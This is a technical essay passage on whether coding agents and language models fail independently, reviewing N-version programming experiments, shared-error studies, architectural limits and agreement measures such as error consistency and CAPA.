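Ron, Baudry and Monperrus conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy, because voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That is a factor of about 3, compared with 19 in 1986. Much of that reduction comes from the one bad program, which the other two programs in a group nearly always outvote. The other 47 programs failed on 173 inputs on average, and groups of three drawn from them would fail on about 123, a reduction by a factor of only about 1.4.

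The difficulty function explains why the gain is so small. On the 419 inputs that caused most of the failures, a randomly chosen program fails with probability 18/48, or 37.5 percent. A vote among three programs fails on them 31 percent of the time, and a vote among five fails 27 percent of the time. Because a single program's failure probability is below one half, adding versions lowers the failure rate, but only slowly.

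Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 (68 percent) never failed, compared with 56 percent of single programs. In most of those groups (10,296), at least two members were flawless, so the third could not affect the result. The other 1,548 (9 percent of all groups) contained two or more faulty programs but never failed because the faults showed up on different inputs.

A system that can stop safely would have let through fewer wrong results by stopping whenever its programs disagreed. Two randomly chosen programs both failed on about 57 inputs per million on average, so a pair that stops on disagreement would let through at most that many wrong results, less than half as many as a vote among three. A group of three that must all agree would let through about 20. Both systems would stop more often, about 660 times per million inputs for the pair.

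The experiment used one problem and one program from each combination, so one lucky or unlucky attempt could represent a whole model. Another run would probably change the exact counts. The Shape of Code reanalysed the published data and got slightly different numbers, 424 to 426 joint failures in each language, but reached the same conclusion about independence.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

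Rodrigo Pato Nogueira, João Campos and two colleagues covered far more problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, published in July 2026. They started with 1,651 contest problems and removed those that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed, along with those that had very short solutions, which left 224. Twelve models wrote programs for each problem in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, using three styles of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model made five attempts at every combination, for a total of about 200,000 programs.

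Each program had to pass three basic tests to enter the analysis, and 41 percent failed. The researchers ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 20 edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Forty percent of all the programs passed every test, and 19 percent passed the basic tests but failed later ones.

The researchers measured whether two programs fail independently by comparing the number of tests that both fail with the number expected by chance. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, the expected number is F₁F₂/T. For example, two programs that each fail 4 of 20 tests would share 0.8 failures on average if they failed independently. A pair's score is the number of standard deviations by which its actual overlap exceeds the expected overlap, so independent failures would give an average score of zero. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary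 tests, and about two thirds of the pairs overlapped significantly more than expected by chance.

On edge cases, the average score rose to 3.39 and the share of significant pairs rose to 72 percent. The rise was even sharper for programs from the same model. However, the score depends on the number of tests as well as the overlap, because it equals the ordinary correlation between the two programs' failures multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. The average score of 2.04 on ten ordinary tests corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.7, and the average of 3.39 on about 20 edge cases corresponds to roughly 0.8. Edge cases therefore seem to make failures coincide more, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

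Model choice mattered most. Pairs of weak models overlapped heavily, with scores as high as 2.40, while the pair of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80. Even the least similar models failed together more often than expected by chance.

The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems by hand. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had the same underlying fault. The task was to work out whether matching values on a grid can be connected, and these programs relied on totals such as the size of the grid without looking at where the values were. Comparing only which inputs fail can therefore make programs look more different than they are. In another problem, many programs repeated a step K times when a direct formula would do, so they all ran out of time on the same large inputs. Of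 the 254 programs that ran out of time in this way, 209 came from four models.

### How much of the possible gain voting delivered

Redundancy effectiveness, introduced at the start as the share of the expected gain that voting delivers, has a precise definition in this study. For each group of three or five programs, the researchers compared three quantities:

- the average reliability of the members, which is the share of them that pass every test
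- the reliability of the vote, which is 1 if the majority is right on every test and 0 otherwise
- the reliability that the vote would have if each member's failures fell on tests at random

The real gain is the vote's reliability minus the average reliability of the group's members. The available gain is the reliability the vote would have if failures were random, minus the same average. Redundancy effectiveness is the sum of the real gains across many groups, divided by the sum of those groups' available gains.

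Suppose that three programs each fail 2 of 20 tests, so none of them is fully correct. If the failures fell at random, the majority would be wrong on any one test with probability 0.028, and would be right on all 20 with probability 0.972²⁰, or 0.57. If voting actually produced a fully correct result in a quarter of such groups, redundancy effectiveness would be 0.25/0.57, or 0.44. That happens to be the value that the researchers found for groups that mixed models:

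| Members of the group | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixing models raised effectiveness, a measure that adjusts for the quality of a group's members, by more than half. All 12 models did better with partners from other models than with copies of themselves. Adding two more versions did not improve effectiveness. Average reliability rose only from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Single-model groups were more reliable than mixed groups, at 0.92 for three versions, because strong models got more of their programs past the basic tests and so supplied more of the single-model groups. Campos and colleagues therefore judge diversity by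 effectiveness instead of reliability.

The measure treats all the tests for a problem as equally hard, although some are too hard for most programs. Under Eckhardt and Lee's model, no real set of versions could therefore be expected to reach the available gain. In the earlier worked example, where 10 percent of inputs were hard, three isolated versions achieved about 77 percent of the reduction in failures that independence predicts. A value of 0.44 reflects both uneven difficulty and faults that the models share for other reasons. Analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately removes only part of the effect of uneven difficulty.

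The 0.44 is also not comparable with the 95 percent that three student programs achieved in 1986, because the 1986 figure is based on failures on individual inputs, whereas this study counts a program as reliable only if it passes every test. Counted by input, the coding agents' vote in the launch interceptor experiment achieved about 66 percent.

### Pairs of contest programs

A third study, *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, took three problems, including the one about chains of numbers, from the contest archive that van der Meulen and Revilla had used to measure the gain from pairing human-written programs. It had 14 models write programs for these problems in C, C++, Java and Pascal, and counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed.

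Pairs of model-written programs, like pairs of human-written ones, generally improved reliability less than they would have if their failures were independent. Which kind of pair improved it more depended on the problem. On a divisibility problem, when single programs failed on average once in 100,000 inputs, model-written pairs failed about 120 times less often than single programs, and human-written pairs about 210 times less often. On the chain problem, when single programs failed on average once in 10,000 inputs, model-written pairs failed about 3,300 times less often, and human-written pairs 168 times less often.

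The largest gains are hard to interpret. When single programs had an average failure rate of one in 10 million, pairs of model-written programs failed about 11,500 times less often. Each program ran on 5,000 inputs, so a faulty one failed on at least 1 in 5,000, and an average of one in 10 million means that at most 1 program in 2,000 was faulty. Two randomly chosen programs would rarely both be faulty, so a pair would fail at least 2,000 times less often than a single program even if all the faulty programs failed on the same inputs. Most of such a gain reflects the number of flawless programs in the pool, which could also be used on their own.

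This may also explain why the study found a large benefit from mixing programming languages when the other two found little. In the chain problem, pairing model-written C++ and Java programs produced a gain of about 44,000 times, compared with about 4,800 for pairs drawn from all languages together, but nearly every program in that range was flawless. One pairing of a human's program with a small model's produced a gain of 2.9 million, which the researchers call deceptive because the human program supplied almost all the reliability.

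Falcon-mamba-7b, a state-space model, was the only non-transformer model in the study. Nearly all its programs were completely incorrect, so the experiment could not show whether a working model with a different architecture would fail on different inputs.

### Voting against the best single version

Campos and colleagues found that no combination of models voting together beat the strongest single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. In the launch interceptor experiment, voting was clearly more reliable than the average program. These findings are compatible because a vote usually beats a version drawn at random, but someone who knows which version is best can often do better by using it alone.

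Correlated failures are only part of the reason. Suppose the best model fails 2 percent of the time and its two partners fail 12 percent each, which is the average in the study. Even if their failures were independent, the vote would still fail 1.9 percent of the time, because the two weaker models would outvote the best one when it was right almost as often as when it was wrong. A vote can improve much on its best member only if the other members are almost as good. Voting can also reduce reliability. For groups drawn from two small models, Ministral-3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7b, voting among five versions was less reliable than an average member.

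In this study, the evidence needed to pick the best model was easy to get. GPT-OSS wrote fully correct programs 80 percent of the time and the weakest models less than 30 percent, so results on a few dozen earlier problems would have been enough to choose between them. Hatton asked whether it is better to have several versions or one good one, and for these models one good version was much better. It failed about one-sixth as often as the average program, while voting among five versions cut failures by only about a quarter.

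Choosing was harder in the launch interceptor experiment because the differences appeared only after testing. The 200-input acceptance test had about an 8 percent chance of catching a program with the circumcircle mistake. About 7,000 inputs would have given a 95 percent chance, if testers had a correct program to check the results against. Without one, comparing the programs would still have helped, since two chosen at random would disagree on the 419 inputs about 48 percent of the time. A developer who investigated the disagreement could fix the fault before the system entered service. The researchers suggest using shared faults in a similar way to find ambiguous parts of a specification.

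Other work on combining models for programming tasks also gives mixed results. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) had ten small open models each suggest ten fixes for each of 525 bugs in Java software. The best model fixed 112 bugs and the ten together fixed 205, so the models had different strengths. But the correct fixes were hard to pick out. When they chose the ten candidates that most resembled the others, at most 40 bugs had a correct fix among the ten. They call this the "popularity trap", because models often produce similar wrong code. Choosing ten candidates that differed as much as possible raised the number to as many as 167.

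With both methods, a bug counted as fixed if any of the ten candidates passed its tests, with no vote on outputs. The gain therefore depends on having tests that can distinguish correct fixes from incorrect ones, much as a recovery block depends on its check. When the researchers took the first few suggestions from each of two models, 17 of the 45 possible pairs fixed fewer bugs than their better member alone. *Selecting and Combining Large Language Models for Scalable Code Clone Detection* (2025) found that, for finding duplicated code, combinations of models often did worse than the best single model on two small company datasets and better on a much larger public one.

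Asking one agent to review another's work can cause similar harm. LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026) reports a trial in which Codex reviewed and revised Claude's programs. Codex repaired 3 of Claude's failures but broke 13 correct solutions, so the share of tasks solved fell from 91.4 to 82.8 percent.

### Newer models

The strongest models in the launch interceptor experiment, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were available in early 2026. The 12 models in the contest study were mostly smaller or older, and the researchers left out the largest ones partly because of cost. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either experiment with later models by the start of October 2026. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system-safety mailing list about an earlier paper, Thomas (2026) recalled that Knight and Leveson had blamed shared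 errors on programmers' similar education. He warned that language models might have a similar weakness, and hoped for more research before anyone relied on the method in safety applications.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) gives some indirect evidence on whether newer models fail independently. Four models from three developers (GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) each completed 43 of 61 coding tasks. If their failures had been independent, all four would have failed together on about 0.5 tasks on average, but they did so on 10. Any two of the models shared 11 to 15 of their 18 failures, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

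The comparison counts whole tasks, not inputs to one program, and some of the 10 tasks that all four models failed may have been too hard for any current model. On the tasks that at least one model solved, the median overlap between pairs of models was much smaller, at 20 percent. Voting could not solve the 10 tasks that every model failed, but the four models together completed 51 others, so a system with a reliable way to check results could gain from trying more than one model on those.

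## Which causes of shared program faults apply to trained models

A program stays the same once an agent has written it, and testers can repair it before it enters service. When models answer questions directly, each model is itself a version, produced by training instead of programming, and each question is an input. Nobody can correct a faulty line in a model. The evidence from programs applies to models only if what makes separate programs fail together also makes separately trained models fail together.

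Four such reasons come up in the experiments with programmers, and each has a counterpart in models:

| Cause of shared faults | In programs | In trained models | Does a new architecture alone remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs hard for everyone | Three points in a line | Questions that most models miss | Only if the difficulty lies in the computation |
| Common misconceptions | Using the circumcircle for the smallest circle | False claims repeated in training text | No |
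| Common reference sources | The same textbooks | Overlapping web text, other models' outputs | No |
| Common tests | One test suite for all versions | Public benchmarks, similar feedback methods | No |

### Questions that nearly every model gets wrong

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compared the answers of twelve models from six developers on 3,076 medical questions. All twelve missed 107 of them. The models tested were right about 82 percent of the time on average, and twelve such models would almost never all miss the same question if they failed independently. But some of the official answers may be wrong. On 94 of the 107 questions, at least eight models chose the same option, which the answer key marked wrong. The researchers inspected those 94 questions and doubted the official answer to 65. An answer key serves the same purpose as Knight and Leveson's gold program,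 and a mistake in it can make models that agree on the right answer look as if they share an error.

Other questions are hard because the models lack the information. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on about 300 multiple-choice questions. All 15 answered the same 31 percent correctly, and nearly all missed the same handful. These included questions about court rulings later than the models' training data and one faulty question with an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Changing a model's architecture would not help it recall a ruling that was missing from its training data.

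*Ten Architectures, One Error* (Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether inputs that are hard for one architecture are also hard for others. It trained ten kinds of model, with equal tuning, to label the land cover in each pixel of the same aerial image, which records 204 wavelengths of light. The ten included a state-space model, a transformer, several convolutional networks (which scan an image with small filters) and older statistical methods.

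Accuracy varied about eleven times as much between architectures as between training runs, yet the architectures failed on many of the same pixels. In one set of runs, all ten models misclassified 1,779 of the 39,191 test pixels, and every model in all five sets misclassified 1,156 of these. Most of the 1,779 shared errors came from mistaking one type of land cover for another that reflects light in a similar way. At least seven models were wrong on roughly 17 percent of all test pixels, so no majority could be right on those pixels. The experiment covers only one scene, and the two strongest models used a smaller image window than their designers intended. But because every model used the same data, the result shows that changing the architecture alone can leave many shared errors.

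Language models show a similar pattern across families. *RankLLM* (2026) scores the difficulty of 35,550 questions by which models fail them, giving more weight to failures by stronger models. It found that none of the 1,000 hardest questions seemed hard mainly because one family of models, such as Qwen or Llama, kept failing them.

Models do not always fail on the same hard questions, however. In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), five models with built-in web search all missed the same 58 percent of a set of difficult research questions. At least one model correctly answered each of the other 179, and for 49 of those, only one model was correct. A second model was therefore useful, but a majority vote would have missed all 49.

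### Errors that many texts repeat

Several of the 1986 students made the same mistake about angles, and many coding agents made the same one about circles. The counterpart in a language model is a false claim that appears often in its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains that large text collections contain many factual errors, which models may reproduce after their initial training. Later tuning reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but can leave other false statements in place or make them more frequent.

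A controlled experiment shows why consistent errors are the most dangerous kind for a vote. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), researchers trained small models on text in which half the answers were correct and half were wrong. When every wrong answer followed the same false rule, the models preferred the correct answer to the false one only 47 percent of the time, which is about chance. When the wrong answers followed many different rules, the models preferred the correct answer to a particular wrong one about 90 percent of the time, though they gave the wrong answers as a group as much probability as they did with a single false rule.

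If the training text contains a consistent false rule, a model of another architecture that fits the text equally well will learn it too, so the wrong votes will concentrate on one answer. Scattered errors split the wrong votes among different answers.

Models can also share a bad habit without sharing a false belief. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on questions such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking because the distance is short, though the car has to be there. Across 1,145 such questions, the best model avoided this kind of mistake 54.8 percent of the time, and the twelve averaged 28 percent. The average failure rate was therefore about 72 percent, well above the 50 percent at which a majority vote becomes worse than a single version.

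The models often gave the relevant fact when asked for it without the misleading details, so the failure was in applying it. The figures overstate how often this happens in everyday use, because the researchers rewrote questions until a strong model failed on them. Failure also tended to vary with general ability and developer. Models from the same company had similar failure patterns, as one would expect if training affects these failures more than the broad type of architecture does.

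### Shared text and borrowed answers

Most language models learn from large copies of the public web, but commercial laboratories rarely disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to measure how much it overlaps. Researchers therefore infer the overlap from the models' errors, and the inference is often weak.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping web text, similar feedback training and similar architecture as possible causes. The paper measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The outcome is the same for every model, so it pushes all their errors in the same direction. If half the events had happened and two forecasters had independently picked probabilities uniformly at random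 between 0 and 1, their errors would still have correlated at 0.75. A correlation of this size is therefore weak evidence for any common cause.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compares how four model families describe 300 writing systems. The families overstated and understated the same features by similar amounts, and the paper concludes that web text was the only thing they had in common. The paper adjusts the error rates for how common each feature is, in the same way for all four families. The raw rates agreed less, so some of the agreement may come from the adjustment.

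Stronger evidence comes from comparing models that differ in how much training they share. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) tested models on sorting documents into categories. On two tasks, pairs of large language models misclassified the same documents about 2.2 times as often as pairs made up of a large language model and RoBERTa, an older, smaller transformer that reads text in both directions and learned the categories mainly from labelled examples. RoBERTa's errors still overlapped with those of the large language models more than twice as much as expected by chance. RoBERTa differs from the other models in both architecture and training, so the comparison can't separate the two effects, but the researchers attribute the gap mainly to what the models learned from.

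Models are linked more directly when one learns from another's answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released smaller models made by further training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on the outputs of its own R1 model. Copying between rival laboratories that keep their methods secret is much harder to document.

Reusing an existing model can make two versions nearly identical. Garg and colleagues found that two Llama models, one built from a text-only relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time when both were wrong. Counting them as two versions would add almost nothing to a vote. A different architecture makes direct reuse harder because developers can't simply copy all the parameters, but they can still train the new model on the old one's answers.

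### Shared tests and feedback

Knight and Leveson gave each program its own acceptance tests, but AI developers test their models on the same public benchmarks. Copies of the questions are online, so models may also be trained on them.

To look for signs that models had already seen test questions, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options of a medical question and asked it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models succeeded about a quarter of the time. This is only a rough measure of exposure, because a model could sometimes work out an unseen question from distinctive options. The models were about as accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct, which suggests that memory of the tests does not explain most of their score. Removing the options and asking for an answer in the model's own words had a much larger effect, lowering average accuracy from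 82.3 to 50.9 percent.

The multiple-choice format can also make models appear to share knowledge gaps when they share only a guessing habit. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali reordered the options, the preference followed the letter, not the question. The pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Studies that count matching wrong options without reordering them may therefore overstate how much two models have in common.

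Training models on similar feedback should improve all of them but make their remaining failures more alike, as Popov and Littlewood predicted for a shared test suite. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that common tests can also encourage an error. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model of any architecture scores higher by guessing than by admitting uncertainty.

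### What each architecture cannot compute

The best argument for using different architectures is that some questions are hard because of how a model computes. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, while a recurrent model, such as a state-space model, has a fixed amount of memory. Each design should therefore struggle with some inputs that the other handles easily.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a limit of transformers and a limit of recurrent models. In the test for transformers, a program gives five variables the values 0 to 4 and swaps pairs of them many times, and the model must give the final value of one variable. Under a widely accepted conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this task for arbitrarily many swaps, because the order of the swaps matters and a long enough sequence needs more successive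 steps than the layers provide. In experiments with small trained models, the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps grew, while a suitable recurrent model stayed nearly perfect.

The test for recurrent models was to recall one item from a long list of zeros and ones. A memory of B bits can distinguish at most 2^B lists, and there are 2^m lists of m items. If m is larger than B, two different lists must leave the memory in the same state, so the model will get at least one item wrong in one of them. The recurrent model was right 83 percent of the time with 64 items and 68 percent with 128, while the transformer remained near perfect. Guessing would give 50 percent. In the Olmo design, one recurrent layer keeps about 1 megabyte of memory however long the text is, while an ordinary attention layer would keep 512 megabytes for a text of about 32,000 word pieces.

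On inputs of these two kinds, the covariance between the architectures' difficulties could be negative, but using two differently named architectures does not guarantee this. Merrill and colleagues note that early state-space models, including Mamba, have the same limit as transformers on the swapping task, so pairing a transformer with Mamba in a vote would gain nothing there. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, found that what a state-space model can compute depends strongly on its internal design. A model that stores numbers with a fixed number of digits can recognise only patterns that need limited memory, so it cannot check brackets nested to any depth.

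Both designs fail on some tasks. Merrill and colleagues tested models on a task that required tracking swaps and then using the result to look up an item in a list. The transformer and the recurrent model both got worse as the task grew, while a hybrid model with both kinds of layer stayed nearly perfect. In a vote among the three, the two failing models could outvote the hybrid.

A language model that writes from left to right may learn that the capital of France is Paris but fail to say which country has Paris as its capital. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains why diffusion language models have this problem much less. Training a diffusion model to fill in a missing word before a visible one strengthens a stored association between the two words, and the model can use the same association when the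 missing word comes after the visible one. The paper proves this for a model with one layer and reports signs of the same mechanism in two large diffusion models.

A diffusion model may make mistakes when it fills in several words at once, because it chooses each one independently of the others. It might fill two blanks with "New Angeles" when either "New York" or "Los Angeles" would fit. *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng, Geng and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of passes the model makes must grow in proportion to the length of the text for the whole text to be correct. A diffusion model that saves time by making few passes over a long chain of reasoning may therefore fail where a left-to-right model succeeds. The large diffusion models in Jeon and colleagues' study are built on transformers, so they differ from left-to-right models mainly in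 how developers train and run them.

How much these limits matter depends on how often they affect ordinary text. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) examines two models from the Allen Institute for AI that share nearly the same data and training recipe. One is a transformer, and the other replaces three quarters of the attention layers with recurrent ones. The hybrid gave the correct next word about 4 percent more probability for words such as nouns and verbs, and about 2 percent more for words such as "the" and "of". The difference nearly vanished when the text repeated an earlier passage, and the transformer was better at predicting closing brackets in a controlled test. Differences this small will seldom change which word a model ranks first.

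The gap was much larger in a test where the models read about two people or objects, each with an attribute, and later had to identify which one had a given attribute. The hybrid stayed above chance at every distance, while the transformer fell below chance at some. Architecture therefore changed which inputs were hard, but mostly on a narrow range of inputs. Size may matter as much. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026), models of similar size but different architectures shared more errors than models of the same architecture but very different sizes, though the study covered only two architectures and very small models.

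Suppose a vote includes two models of different architectures that each fail on 5 percent of inputs. On 4 percent, both fail because their training text was wrong or lacked the needed information. Each also fails on a different 1 percent because of its own computational limits. They therefore fail together on 4 percent of inputs, 16 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. If the proportions were reversed, they would fail together on 1 percent, still four times the independent rate. Models that write out their reasoning can further reduce the share of failures caused by computational limits, because a transformer that records each swap can look back at the last result.

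### Where the comparison with programs breaks down

Models fail far more often than the programs Butler and Finelli considered, which makes common errors easier to study. If two models each miss 10 percent of questions, a test of 1,000 questions would show about 10 joint errors under independence, and 50 would be clear evidence against it. Rare and severe errors are still impractical to study this way because, as with critical software, testers would need too many inputs to see even one joint error. Agreement on exam questions is a poor guide to these rare errors, which may have different causes.

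Many of a model's errors recur when it is run again, but a good share change. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models that process images on following winding paths and listing eight colours in order. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence between 42 and 74 percent of the time, depending on the model. Such matches would rarely happen by chance, so many errors are built into the model.

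*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) examines models that grade other models' answers. Judgements that stayed the same when repeated were right much more often than those that varied, but 60 percent of all errors (1,213 of 2,014) were among the highly consistent judgements. Asking the same model again would not reveal these errors, but another model might if it did not share the mistake. Errors that do vary are independent only if the runs are properly separate. Ali found no detectable pattern across questions when one model's answers were drawn independently, but found one when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. In Salako and Strigini's terms, the seed and the examples are common influences.

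The form of the answer also affects how often wrong answers match by chance. Two wrong true-or-false results, as in the launch interceptor problem, always match. Two models that choose at random among the three wrong options of a multiple-choice question match one time in three. Wrong free-form answers rarely match by chance. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested language models on Dutch word puzzles and found 18,866 different wrong answers. When two models give the same unusual wrong answer, the errors probably share a cause.

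Comparing free-form answers adds a weakness, because two correct answers may use different words. Nananukul and Kejriwal used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to decide whether each answer matched the official one. In a working system, every version would depend on such a judge, and the judge might make the same mistakes as the models whose answers it compares.

Laboratories are also much less isolated than the students in the 1986 experiment were. AI researchers publish papers, move between companies, build on each other's open models and train on web pages that may contain other models' text. Avizienis's procedure required a coordinator to record such exchanges, but no one does this for AI laboratories, so nobody can trace a shared error to its source. Architectures spread in the same way. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid, also appears, with a small difference, in Alibaba's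 Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 and in Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear. Several laboratories are therefore likely to use a new architecture that works well within a year or two.

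## Shared errors among models of different architectures

Public leaderboards, which rank language models on standard tests, often publish each model's answer to every question. Researchers can use these records to count how often two existing models make the same mistake. Garg and colleagues made a large count of this kind in 2025, covering more than 350 models and three sets of data:

- Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options
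- HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford University, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options
- a test of their own, in which 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions

Error agreement on the two leaderboards is how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered incorrectly. On HELM, two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match 33 percent of the time, while the average pair matched 60 percent. On Hugging Face, random choices would match 13 percent of the time, while the average pair matched 42 percent. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of the pairs on HELM exceeded the random rate.

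Error agreement is measured only on questions that both models miss, so it leaves out how often that happens. Suppose two models each miss 10 percent of questions, independently, and always choose the same wrong answer when they both miss. Their error agreement is 100 percent, yet they give the same wrong answer on only 1 percent of questions. The accuracy of a vote among models depends on both quantities.

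The résumé test has a different weakness. Garg and colleagues defined each model's error as its rating minus a person's rating, and found a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of models from different companies. Because they subtracted the same person's rating from both models' ratings, any quirk in that rating appears in both errors and raises the correlation. The forecasting study that compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini has the same problem.

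### Developer, architecture and accuracy

Garg and colleagues then used regression to estimate the effect of each shared feature while holding the others fixed. The table shows how often a pair of models gives the same wrong answer when both err, and how many percentage points each shared feature adds to that rate.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, different base architectures, average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% (architecture not recorded) |
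| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not recorded |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

Models make more similar errors when they share an architecture or a developer. But a pair on Hugging Face that shares neither still gives the same wrong answer 27 percentage points more often than random choice would produce, and sharing an architecture adds fewer than 8 points. Highly accurate models also make similar errors, even when they come from different developers. On HELM, raising the accuracy of both models by one standard deviation increases the similarity of their errors about six times as much as sharing a developer does.

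Nearly all the models on the leaderboard are transformers, so the architecture label mostly distinguishes one family of transformer from another. Individuals made many of these models by further training a released one. Models trained from the same release share a label, so the 7.6-point architecture figure combines the effects of a shared design and shared starting parameters.

Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 were both wrong on about 22 percent of the HELM questions. They chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of those, or all but about four of roughly 3,000 questions. Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

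Shared errors matter even when the models' outputs are not combined by voting. Garg and colleagues simulated a labour market in which every firm ranks the same applicants for the same job and interviews its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so their rejections were not necessarily mistakes. In a related simulation, firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models. The latest models' judgements were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

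### Allowing for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, removed this effect when they compared image-recognition systems with people. Their measure, error consistency, starts with the share of items that both get right or both get wrong. If the two have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and fail independently, the expected share is:

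expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Error consistency, written κ, is the excess over this figure as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two models are each right on 80 percent of questions and their errors are independent, they should be both right or both wrong on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68 percent of questions. If the actual figure is 80 percent, κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. κ is 0 when the overlap is what chance would produce and 1 when the models fail on exactly the same questions.

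For two models with the same failure rate p, the definition rearranges into a form that is easy to use:

P(both fail) = p² + κp(1 − p)

The second term, like the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, is the difference between the actual rate of joint failure and the rate expected under independence. When p is 20 percent, the models in the example fail together on 10 percent of questions, compared with 4 percent if their failures were independent.

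Error consistency treats all wrong answers as the same. Two models that miss the same half of the questions score 1 even if they never choose the same wrong option, although a vote could tell their answers apart. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected this with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It uses the probability that each model assigns to every option:

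1. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. This gives the chance that the models would pick the same answer if each drew one at random according to its probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
2. Find the average probability that each model gives to the correct option. An imaginary independent pair would assign the same average probabilities to correct options and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. The agreement of this pair is the expected agreement.
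3. Put the two figures into the formula for κ.

On questions with ten options, two models that each assign the correct answer an average probability of 0.5 would agree by chance 27.8 percent of the time (0.5² + 0.5²/9). If they actually agree 40 percent of the time, their CAPA is 0.17.

CAPA assumes that chance errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, so when two models both choose an unusually tempting wrong option, it counts this as similarity between them. It also gives hesitant models low scores even if they are identical. For example, two copies of a model that gives each option of a yes-or-no question a probability of one half have a CAPA of 0. Goel and colleagues therefore repeated their main analysis using only each model's top answer and got similar results.

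That analysis covered 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. CAPA rose steadily with accuracy. It did so in all 14 subjects of one test and most tasks of the other, and the rise was steeper among models further trained to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar examples for this training.

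Faulty answer keys, like the one Nananukul and Kejriwal found in a medical test, could produce part of the trend. If 2 percent of a test's official answers are wrong, those questions make up one-twentieth of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60 percent, but up to two-fifths of those of a model that scores 95 percent. Difficulty and faulty keys are unlikely to be the main cause, however, because questions with faulty keys should be concentrated among those that the fewest models get "right", and Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on the hardest questions.

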